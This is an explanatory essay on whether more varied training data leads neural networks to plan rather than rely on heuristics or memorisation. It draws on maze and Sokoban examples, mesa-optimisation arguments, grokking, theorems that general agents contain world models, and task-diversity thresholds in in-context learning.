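# Training diversity and whether AI models learn to plan or learn heuristics

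## What planning, heuristics and memorisation are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a picture, a passage of text or the state of a game, into an output, such as a label, a word or a move. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They choose examples or practice environments, score the network's outputs on them, and run gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, the score is a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The training distribution is the collection of examples or environments, together with how often each kind occurs.

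A network can score well on its training distribution by using different internal procedures. It may have memorised the answers, it may apply heuristics (rules of thumb), or it may plan, which means working out where possible actions lead and choosing among them. The difference shows in situations that training did not cover. It also matters for safety, because a system that plans can reach an aim by steps that nobody showed it. Researchers have not settled whether more varied and more difficult training data pushes networks towards planning, and the answer depends on how "planning" and "varied" are defined.

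The score alone does not show what procedure produced it. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) explains that a large network has astronomically many parameter settings that fit its training examples perfectly but disagree widely on other inputs. Gradient descent finds one of them. A network can fit its examples without learning a general rule. Large networks reach zero training error even when experimenters replace the correct labels with random ones, which can only be memorised. Levine cites a result that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labelling of *n* points in *d* dimensions. For a thousand images of 784 pixels each, that is 2,784 parameters, a tiny network by current standards.

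Engineers therefore keep some examples back and test the network on those. This exposes pure memorisation but can miss other differences between models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the same training process can produce many models that score equally well on the held-out examples but behave very differently in use. Its examples range from computer vision to medical genomics.

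### Three ways through a maze

Suppose an agent starts at the entrance of a small grid maze, moves one square at a time, and earns a reward for reaching the exit. Three separate training runs each produce an agent that reaches the exit of the training maze in the same twelve moves.

One agent has a stored list of twelve turns, starting with right, right, up. This is memorisation, which means storing the answers to particular training cases. Another agent follows the rule "head towards the exit" and always steps onto the open neighbouring square closest to the exit. This rule is a heuristic because it maps features of the situation (where the exit lies, which squares are open) to an action without working out consequences. The third agent runs a search, which is one way to plan. A search explores many possible paths to find one that meets a goal. The agent might mark every square one step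 from the entrance, then every square two steps away, and continue until it marks the exit, then trace the route back to the entrance.

Now suppose someone moves a wall so that it blocks the seventh square of the old route. The agent with the list walks into the wall, and the rest of its list is useless because the later turns assume a position it never reached. The agent following "head towards the exit" may get around the wall. But if the wall closes off a pocket with the exit just behind it, the agent enters the pocket, steps back because no other square is open, and repeats this indefinitely. The search, run on the new layout, returns a route around the wall even if that route starts by leading away from the exit. The search requires more computation, and it depends on a correct map. If the map still showed the wall in its old place, the search would return a path that runs through the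 wall's new position.

If the wall had moved somewhere far from the route, the agent with the list would have carried on as before, and we would have learned nothing about it from the test. A heuristic can also generalise very well without any prediction. For example, keeping your left hand on the wall leads you through any maze whose entrance and exit are both in the outer wall, wherever the inner walls stand, provided a way through exists. So an agent that copes with moved walls has not simply stored a list, but it may still not be planning.

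Other heuristics, called shortcuts, depend on an accidental regularity in the training distribution and fail when it is absent. If every training maze has its exit in the top right corner, "go up or right whenever possible" may do as well as a rule that uses the exit's actual position, but only while the exit stays there. The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. A standard fully connected network learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted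 the answer. More test pictures with the old arrangement could not have revealed which rule it had learned, because all three rules succeed on them.

Animals do the same. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

"Heuristic" has another meaning in older AI research. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes heuristics as hand-made features that steer a search towards the most promising parts of the tree of possible moves. The 1997 match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov marked the success of this approach. A heuristic in this sense helps a planner, whereas the kind contrasted with planning picks the action on its own.

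### Sokoban

Much of the evidence on learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981. The player walks around a warehouse, seen from above, and has to push every box onto a target square. Moving into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player cannot push two boxes at once and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there and a box against a wall can only slide along it. A single push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the player runs out of things to try.

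Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use Sokoban levels with an eight-by-eight board, four boxes and four targets. Their agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.01 for every step. These rewards encourage a simple heuristic, which is to push each box to the nearest target. This collects points quickly, but on many levels it leaves a box blocking the only corridor through which another has to pass. The agent has no easy general method to learn instead, because Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, as Joseph Culberson showed in 1997, and nobody knows a method for solving such problems that stays fast as the puzzles grow. Since a computer can generate levels by the hundred thousand, experimenters can control how many an agent practises on and test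 it on others.

### Two definitions of planning

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning assume that the agent has an explicit world model, an internal representation it can use to predict the effects of its actions. A standard example is the game-playing system MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it in a search algorithm that its designers wrote to compare moves. These definitions are of little help with "model-free" agents, which are built without an explicit world model or a search algorithm. If such an agent plans, it learned to do so during training.

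Bush and colleagues do not require an explicit model but keep the other requirements. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent that heads for the exit forms no plan. An agent that chose a route at random and followed it would have a plan but would not have evaluated it, and one whose predictions had no effect on its moves would be forecasting but not planning. The definition covers planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a model during training to practise for later. It is close to the view in classical AI, where planning is a search for actions that lead from the present state to a goal state, and to one in neuroscience, where planning means choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

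Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, had earlier defined planning instead by what an observer can measure from outside. A planning agent should generalise with relative ease to new situations, because it can work out an answer for the chess position in front of it, whereas a fixed function will struggle to store good answers for every position. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also do better with extra time to think, because a longer search can explore more. Guez and colleagues also argued against definitions by mechanism, asking whether a definition should rule out a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

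Whether a network plans or only imitates planning matters for predicting its behaviour in unfamiliar positions, because the imitation may hold only near the cases on which the network learned it. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs good moves in familiar positions. Each behavioural sign of planning also has other possible causes. The left-hand rule is a heuristic that generalises, a simple rule takes little data to learn, and extra time improves any calculation that works by repeated refinement, whether or not it compares courses of action. Bush and colleagues note that the planning-like behaviour of Sokoban agents of the type Guez and colleagues built might come from "complex learned heuristics", so they examined the inside of such an agent.

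In extreme cases, networks with different mechanisms behave identically. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small networks, one with internal loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs follow the same statistical laws. No test of behaviour can tell them apart, but recording from a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of ordinary trained networks that had different training histories followed by a long period of common training. Average accuracy was 98.6 per cent for one history and 98.5 per cent for the other, but the paired networks disagreed on 2.74 per cent of predictions and their internal representations remained measurably different. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms, because networks with different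 representations may still follow the same procedure, but it shows that matching accuracy does not guarantee the same predictions or representations.

The mechanistic definition has its own drawback, which is that researchers must guess what a plan would look like inside a network before they can look for one. If they find nothing, they may have guessed wrong. It seems best to define planning by mechanism and treat the behavioural marks as evidence, which is often the only evidence available.

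### Degrees and mixtures

Neither definition requires an agent to plan all the time or far ahead. An agent in the maze could head towards the exit but first check the next three squares for a dead end. It would avoid short dead ends but walk into long ones. How far ahead the agent predicts, and how often the prediction changes its move, matter more than whether we call this planning.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, expects networks to contain "a messy stack of heuristics" with some abilities that resemble search, and expects those abilities to grow gradually as models become more powerful. (A mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, is a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective.) The essay compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who relies on heuristics shaped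 by years of slower calculation. The main reason for expecting heuristics is that a network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers cannot repeat an operation indefinitely, and a search with one step per layer would probably do worse than good heuristics in the same space. This argument covers transformers, the design behind most language models, and convolutional networks. The essay acknowledges that the argument would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence, which can apply the same layers repeatedly. The Sokoban agents of Guez and colleagues are recurrent, so the argument may not apply to them.

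Language models also use different methods for different tasks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, solved some programming tasks by planning and others by improvising, with no clear rule for which method it used. Planning is a way of choosing and can be done badly; in some cases the model planned towards a wrong answer.

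### Four things "diversity" can mean

Training diversity often means the number of distinct levels or tasks. Guez and colleagues trained agents on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 Sokoban levels. The standard protocol for Procgen, a widely used set of video games with computer-generated levels, allows 200 levels for training. Using more levels makes memorisation harder, since the network would have to store more lists of turns, but does not by itself make it less likely to learn heuristics.

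*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) groups the ways levels can differ into changes to the starting state (where the walls and boxes are), the dynamics (what actions do), the observations (how things look) and the reward. Of the 55 environments it lists, 76 per cent vary the state and only 35 per cent the dynamics, largely because rearranging objects is easier than rebuilding a simulator. The kind of variation affects what an agent has to learn. If a million mazes differ only in the colour of their walls, an agent can solve them all with one memorised list of turns.

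Difficulty can vary while everything else stays fixed. Guez and colleagues sorted their Sokoban levels into unfiltered, medium and hard sets, and made the harder two by filtering levels according to whether an agent had solved them. In mazes with no dead ends, search has no advantage over the rule "head towards the exit", even if there are ten million such mazes.

Lastly, training sets differ in whether a shortcut works on them. Kirk and colleagues discuss training sets in which two factors always change together, so an agent cannot learn that they vary independently. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, and a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly. Geirhos and colleagues observe that such regularities persist when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. A few mazes with the exit in unusual places would discourage the heuristic "go up or right" more than any number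 of mazes with the exit in the top right corner.

These properties tend to vary together. A larger random sample of levels will usually contain more of the rare hard ones, and a few on which a shortcut fails. So when an experiment varies only the number of levels, another property of the sample may cause the result.

### The ability to plan and the goal of the plan

A system's search ability, the accuracy of its world model and its goal are separate properties. A search over routes needs a destination, but the procedure is the same for any destination. Levine's example is a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even a drone with a harmless goal can be dangerous if its world model is wrong. If its map marks a motorway as the delivery address, it will leave the pizza in traffic.

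Training may fix one of these and leave another open. In the earlier example, the exit is always in the top right corner, so an agent that plans routes to the corner earns the same reward as one that plans routes to the exit. Varying the walls rewards the ability to find routes, and both agents can find their way around a moved wall. If the exit is moved, however, the corner-seeking agent travels efficiently to an empty square, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Levine warns against assuming that an agent adopts its training reward as its own goal, and notes that the same behaviour can fit many different pairings of a world model with a goal.

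## Why varied training might favour planning

The work of finding a way through a maze can be done in advance, by training that shapes a rule to suit the maze, or on arrival, by the trained network searching for a route. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that searching on arrival becomes more advantageous as the training environment grows more diverse.

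### Paying in advance or on arrival

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of options, so picking one policy (a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation) out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Guaranteeing some minimum level of performance requires ruling out enough bad policies, which takes a minimum number of bits. Either training or the trained network can supply these bits.

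Suppose that training has *P* bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and that the environment consists of *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend *f*(*x*) of its bits on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits to each instance when the network runs. The other *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning rules for particular instances. No rule serves two instances, so each instance gets one *N*th of that tuning, and its total is

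(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the value of *x* that makes this total largest. The amount required, *f*(*x*), cannot exceed *P*, and the network's computing power limits *x*. As *N* grows, each instance gets less tuning, but the search still applies in full to whichever instance the network faces.

As a made-up example, suppose *P* is 1,000, *x* is at most 40, and each bit of search takes five bits to build, so that *f*(*x*) = 5*x*. The full search procedure then takes 200 bits and leaves 800 for tuning.

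| Instances (*N*) | Bits per instance, tuning only | Bits per instance, with full search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 840 |
| 4 | 250 | 240 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 10 | 48 |

With fewer than five instances, the search procedure takes more bits to build than it provides, and with a hundred instances it provides 40 of the 48 bits. The best choice jumps from no search to full search because every bit of search takes the same number of bits to build here. If each further bit took more to build than the last, training would add search until the next bit took *N* bits to build, and the amount of search would rise gradually with *N*.

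As long as the budget *P* is at least *f*(*x*), its size does not affect the comparison. Search is favoured whenever *N* is greater than *f*(*x*)/*x*, the average budget used per bit of search. So in this model, more varied training favours search, but longer training on the same few instances does not. If a search procedure is useless until its parts work together, and reaching that point takes 300 bits, the full procedure takes 500 bits, and the number of instances must exceed 12.5, rather than five, for search to be favoured. With a budget of less than 300 bits, training cannot build the procedure however many instances there are.

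Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and offer biological evolution as an analogy. Evolution has to tune plants for a huge range of circumstances at once, so plants follow simple policies, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in the circumstances they meet. They do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. They also thought that most networks of their time would consist of heuristics, because engineers used far more computing power to train a network than to run it. If the toy model is right, keeping a system's training tasks narrow would make a learned optimiser less likely, as they suggest.

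Their main examples of problems that heuristics alone can't solve are chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs of 2019 used a tree search written by engineers. The evidence from these games is mixed. According to *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, the network inside DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 3,055 even when it chooses moves without the tree search. But that network learned by imitating the results of the search, so its heuristics may encode much of what the search found.

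The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels of detail. *N* is certainly not the number of training levels. Suppose a hundred mazes fall into four families, and one rule solves every maze in a family. Training then has four policies to tune instead of a hundred, so each gets 250 bits, and search no longer has the advantage. The left-hand rule is the extreme case, because adding more mazes of the kind it solves leaves *N* at one. In this model, variety favours search only when it breaks rules that would otherwise work for many instances.

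### Short programs

Hubinger and colleagues also give a compression argument, which can apply even without varied training. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions. If a good policy would be very long when written out case by case, a shorter program with the same behaviour has an advantage, and that program could be a search procedure.

If the route through a maze passes 10,000 junctions, each with two ways on, a list of the turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that explores outwards from the entrance until it finds the exit might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, whatever the size of the maze. A training process that selected the shortest program could therefore produce a solver for all mazes from only one. Variety strengthens the effect, because the lists for a hundred such mazes take a million bits, while the program stays the same. If the right answers were random, there would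 be no structure for a shorter program to exploit.

However, a preference for short programs favours a heuristic over search wherever the heuristic works and is shorter, as the left-hand rule is in some mazes.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* doubts that search fits well in networks of fixed depth, and *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, another online essay, turns this doubt into an objection to the compression argument. The length of a program doesn't measure how long it takes to run. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a calculation of fixed size, which the essay pictures as at most 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any search inside the network uses computation that could have run better heuristics.

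The essay concedes that search might still have the advantage in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. Its author and a commenter also disagree about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours. The commenter argues that simple behaviours correspond to more of the possible parameter settings, so training from a random start is more likely to land on one. The author replies that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm, a measure of size, which is not the same as a short description.

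### The cost of memorising

Researchers can measure the size of a network's parameters much more easily than the length of its shortest description. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use parameter size to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones until it has trained for much longer. They suppose that a circuit, or internal mechanism, that memorises the training examples competes inside the network with one that computes the answer by a general method and takes longer to learn.

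Both circuits get the training examples right, but the error falls further if the network becomes more confident, which usually requires larger parameters. However, engineers commonly add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which favours smaller parameters. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters, and training gradually shifts strength towards the more efficient circuit.

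The memorising circuit has to store each new training example, while the general circuit already gives the right answer and needs nothing added. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for a very small dataset and the general method more efficient for a large one, with a critical dataset size at which they are equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this on small one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, a task with 12,769 possible questions. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random answers. Earlier research had identified the general method as a trigonometric calculation. To isolate it, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that this calculation accounted for over 95 per cent of the size of the output. For a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger parameters as the dataset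 grew, but the general ones did not.

The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the general method should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Nobody had reported this effect before, but it appeared when tested. Accuracy on new questions fell from near perfect to near zero as the experimenters reduced the size of the second dataset past a threshold. As the theory also predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not change the threshold. Near the critical size, the two circuits can balance. Among 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 questions, at least six settled at middling accuracy on new questions, and one illustrative run reached 83 per cent.

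This is good evidence that larger datasets can turn a network away from memorising, even when memorising fits every training example. Experimenters have also found thresholds in the number of training tasks in other settings. The theory is incomplete, since grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. They also warn that the sharp change depends on two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas realistic tasks involve many mechanisms with a range of efficiencies.

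The trigonometric calculation is a general method, but it does not compare courses of action, so it leaves a gap in the case for planning. A heuristic that gave the right move in every maze would, like a search, need no extra capacity as the number of mazes grew. The reasoning therefore supports search only if the available heuristics have exceptions. If a heuristic solves 95 per cent of mazes and the network memorises the rest, the network has to store 50 exceptions in a set of 1,000 mazes and 5,000 in a set of 100,000. An accurate search has no exceptions to store, so with enough mazes it should need less capacity than the heuristic. This would take far more mazes if the heuristic failed on only one in 100,000, and a network might leave the exceptions unsolved.

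### Obstacles to learning a search

Gradient descent might not find a search algorithm even if search would be the best solution. It improves a network in small steps, so it needs a path of intermediate networks along which performance mostly rises. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability, and they worry that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. For example, a network gains nothing from generating routes if it cannot tell which ones reach the exit.

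Some forms of planning, such as checking a few squares ahead for dead ends, may be easier to learn. Checking each extra square brings some reward, so gradient descent could lengthen the look-ahead gradually. Whether a complete search has such useful intermediate stages depends on the task and the network's design.

Running time is a separate obstacle to planning. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training, and a penalty on program length to favour search. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a learned optimiser. A network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute, which makes search more practical. Recurrent networks do this by passing information from one step to the next, and a language model does something similar when it writes out its reasoning.

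*Clarifying mesa-optimization* applies the argument from limited depth to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. It predicts that networks trained on small versions of the problem will use heuristics instead of rediscovering the standard exact algorithms, and it predicts the same for networks that solve mazes or play chess. A commenter disagrees about the knapsack problem and expects a network to learn an exact algorithm if it has enough layers to run it.

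Another commenter cites evidence that a fixed depth may be less restrictive than it looks. In an experiment by Garg and colleagues, 12-layer transformers learned to infer a small network's behaviour from examples in their input, and did about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples. The experiment compared only results, so the transformers may have used a quite different procedure. But it weakens the idea that a 12-layer network can do only what 12 steps of a standard algorithm would do.

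The content of the training data may matter as well as its variety. People often plan, so a system that predicts what they do or write may need to model their planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a system could use the same mechanism to choose its own actions. On this view, text written by people might encourage planning even where equally varied data from another source would not.

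### One general search or many local rules

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* with two further arguments for expecting search. He defines search as any process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Trying every plan is one way to do this, but usually a very inefficient one.

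Wentworth first argues that a search can use heuristics without becoming narrow. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is easy to calculate and gives a reasonable guess about which squares to explore first. This works for any exit. More generally, dropping some of a problem's constraints gives an easier problem, whose solution guides the search for a solution to the original. A network could therefore generate heuristics as it needed them, instead of storing a separate set for each goal.

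His other argument concerns subproblems. To push a box left in Sokoban, the player must first walk to its right side, which is a route-finding problem with a new destination. A search procedure that accepts any destination can solve both the main problem and the smaller ones inside it. So training that rewards short programs should favour one search with an adjustable goal over several searches with fixed goals. Varied tasks would increase this advantage because they require a wider range of subgoals.

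The best reply is again that a general procedure has to fit within the network's depth and memory, and is worth that space only if the tasks keep presenting new subproblems. The essay's author also thinks that complex strategy does not require search, and gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II and very likely does not evaluate many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero, by contrast, considers tens of thousands of positions before it chooses a move in a board game.

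Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "search". The essay reserves the word for procedures that evaluate many candidates, and describes a person who considers a few dozen possibilities as "not very search-like". Wentworth would call that search if the person's reasoning worked on a broad class of problems. Planning needs only two candidates to compare, so the argument against searching through thousands of options is weaker as an argument against planning.

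Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives a different account of what training produces. It describes human values as many "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, so they become more likely in similar situations.

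If artificial agents learn in the same way, a more varied environment might produce more of these context-dependent influences. An agent that encountered mazes, locked doors and moving obstacles would learn habits for each, and training would not require it to replace them with a single search procedure.

Wentworth objects that a large collection of such rules takes much longer to describe than a search with a simple objective, so a training process that favours compactness should avoid such a collection. This objection depends on how strongly gradient descent favours compactness, which is unresolved. Shard theory is also hard to test, because its early versions did not define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one inside a network.

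Shard theory doesn't rule out planning either. In fuller versions, shards compete to influence a planner, and the more strategic ones tend to gain control because they can steer the agent away from situations that activate the others. So the theory counts more against the idea that training produces a single fixed objective than against the idea that it produces some ability to plan.

### Competence at many goals requires a world model

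All these arguments concern the procedure that training is likely to produce. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, whatever its training or design.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, and the chances of each outcome do not change over time. The agent takes a goal as part of its input and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Goals consist of sub-goals that the agent has to meet in order, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal can also let the agent choose which of two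 sequences to complete.

Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that it can handle. The failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent: for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Let *p* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate *p* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

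√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.5 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value when *n* = 101, and within 0.01 when *n* = 10,001. So even an agent that achieves half the best possible success rate must contain accurate information if it can handle long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception. If the probability is 0.01, the error bound for the agent with *n* = 101 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent might contain almost no information about that event.

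In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. For example, a gate might open with an unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. The experimenter sets a goal with two alternatives: step left first, then push the gate 100 times and have it open at most *r* times, or step right first, then push it 100 times and have it open more than *r* times. A competent agent chooses the likelier alternative. The experimenter repeats the question with increasing values of *r*. If the agent switches from right to left when *r* reaches 30, the gate opens about 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter can therefore work out what the agent knows about the gate from its first steps, without examining its internal workings.

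By contrast, an agent that aims only at the next state can be perfect at such goals even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices, as Richens and colleagues prove. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how often that action works. Richens and colleagues also tested the theory in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As they gave an agent more experience, it could handle deeper goals, and the model they extracted from it became more accurate. This held even though the agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption.

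In this theorem, diversity means a variety of goals within one environment. An agent that must handle a variety of environments may need to learn more. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. Richens and colleagues cite this proof and show that an agent can meet the conditions of their own theorem without all of that causal knowledge.

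*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The result still holds if the agent cannot see the full state. It also holds if the agent chooses partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. For deterministic agents in fully visible environments, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the sequences get longer.

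An agent can have a world model without using it to plan. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the model exists but not that the agent plans with it. For example, a vast table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, because an experimenter could extract the same probabilities from it, but an agent using the table would choose actions without predicting anything. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply it to many kinds of system, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

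Cifuentes's proof shows how little planning the theorem's goals can require. After its first step, an agent can achieve the best possible result by moving at random, since there is no deadline and it will eventually return to the gate. It only has to reason about which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if delays were penalised.

However, training is unlikely to produce the table, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth. An agent trained on many goals can benefit from storing knowledge about the environment once and using it for all of them. If that knowledge takes a form that the rest of the network can use, training has less to build before the network can plan. In the made-up example, an existing world model that reduced the bits needed for search from five to two would lower the break-even point from five instances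 to two.

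## How many different tasks a model needs before it stops memorising

A network that learns to add with remainders stops memorising once its dataset passes a critical size. A similar change can happen when experimenters train a model on more distinct tasks of the same kind. The most controlled experiments use small transformers that learn to infer a rule from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. A language model does this when it receives three English words with their French translations and translates a fourth, without any change to its parameters.

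### Recalling a task or working it out

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The transformer receives up to 16 examples and must predict the output for the next set of inputs. Each example has eight input numbers and one output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The researchers trained only on a fixed set of tasks, drawn at random beforehand. The inputs and noise were new every time, so a transformer could not do well by memorising individual examples, but it could memorise the tasks.

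A network that has stored the tasks can check how well each one fits the examples in its input, then average them with far more weight on the good fits. If task *i* has a total squared error of *E*ᵢ on the examples, its weight in the average is proportional to

exp(−*E*ᵢ / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most of the experiments. No method does better on the training tasks. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard formula that calculates the hidden weights *w* directly from the examples:

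*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*.

Here *X* contains the inputs, *y* contains the outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. Ridge regression needs no stored tasks, and it is the best method when a task can have any weights from the range that produced the training tasks.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each task has a single weight and the only training tasks have weights of 1 and −1. A new task has a weight of 0.5, and the network receives one example, with an input of 2 and an output of 1. The stored weight of 1 predicts an output of 2, a squared error of 1, and the stored weight of −1 predicts −2, a squared error of 9. The recall method therefore favours 1 over −1 by a factor of nearly nine million, and answers as if the new task's weight were 1. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 2 / (4 + 0.25), or about 0.47, which is close to the true weight.

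With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers' errors matched those of the recall method, very low on the training tasks and high on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper boundary when they kept the set of tasks fixed and gave the network more training sequences for each one. With 16,384 tasks or somewhat fewer, the extra data moved the network towards recall and made it worse at new tasks, but with 32,768 or more, it moved the network towards ridge regression and made it better at them.

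The result above the threshold is surprising because recall would have given a lower training error. In the standard run, the network received 128 million sequences, so even with 32,768 tasks it saw each one about 3,900 times. Yet it learned a method that was slightly worse for those tasks and much better for others. Raventós and colleagues also compared the network with a version of the recall method that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount. At moderate numbers of training tasks, the network did better than this version on new tasks, so it was not simply recalling the training tasks imprecisely.

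The threshold depends on the problem and the network. In a larger network that could handle all three list lengths, it was roughly 16,000 tasks for lists of eight weights, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. It therefore grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list, although the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. For a smaller transformer, with four layers instead of eight, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or widening the network raised it. This may be because a larger network can memorise more tasks.

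Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered the threshold but also made the networks less accurate. In the modular addition experiments, its strength did not affect the critical dataset size. The explanation of grokking in terms of efficient circuits therefore does not directly apply to the number of tasks.

### Two thresholds and their causes

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces how a two-layer transformer computes its predictions, which comparing them with two formulas does not show. The tasks are simple enough to make this possible. Each is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With ten symbols, a chain is a table of 100 probabilities, such as a 60 per cent chance that B follows A. The network receives a sequence from one chain and predicts each next symbol.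 Diversity is measured by the number of chains in training.

A method that works for any chain is to look back at earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what followed them. The network does this with an induction head, a mechanism that researchers had already found in language models. The network's first layer attaches a copy of the previous symbol to each position. The second layer finds the positions whose attached copy matches the current symbol, and averages the symbols at those positions. If the current symbol is A, and B followed three of A's five earlier occurrences, the predicted chance of B is about 60 per cent.

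The memorising mechanism instead identifies which training chain produced the sequence. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second averages these codes into one summary, and a later part of the network uses the summary to retrieve the stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking the summary from a sequence produced by one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network's predictions then matched the chain from which the summary was taken.

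Two thresholds separate these outcomes. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learns to recall chains and never forms the induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a difference in speed. The induction head takes about the same number of training steps to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. The network's output mixes the predictions of both mechanisms, and training increases the share of whichever predicts better at the time. The other mechanism has less influence on the output, so it receives smaller updates and may never develop.

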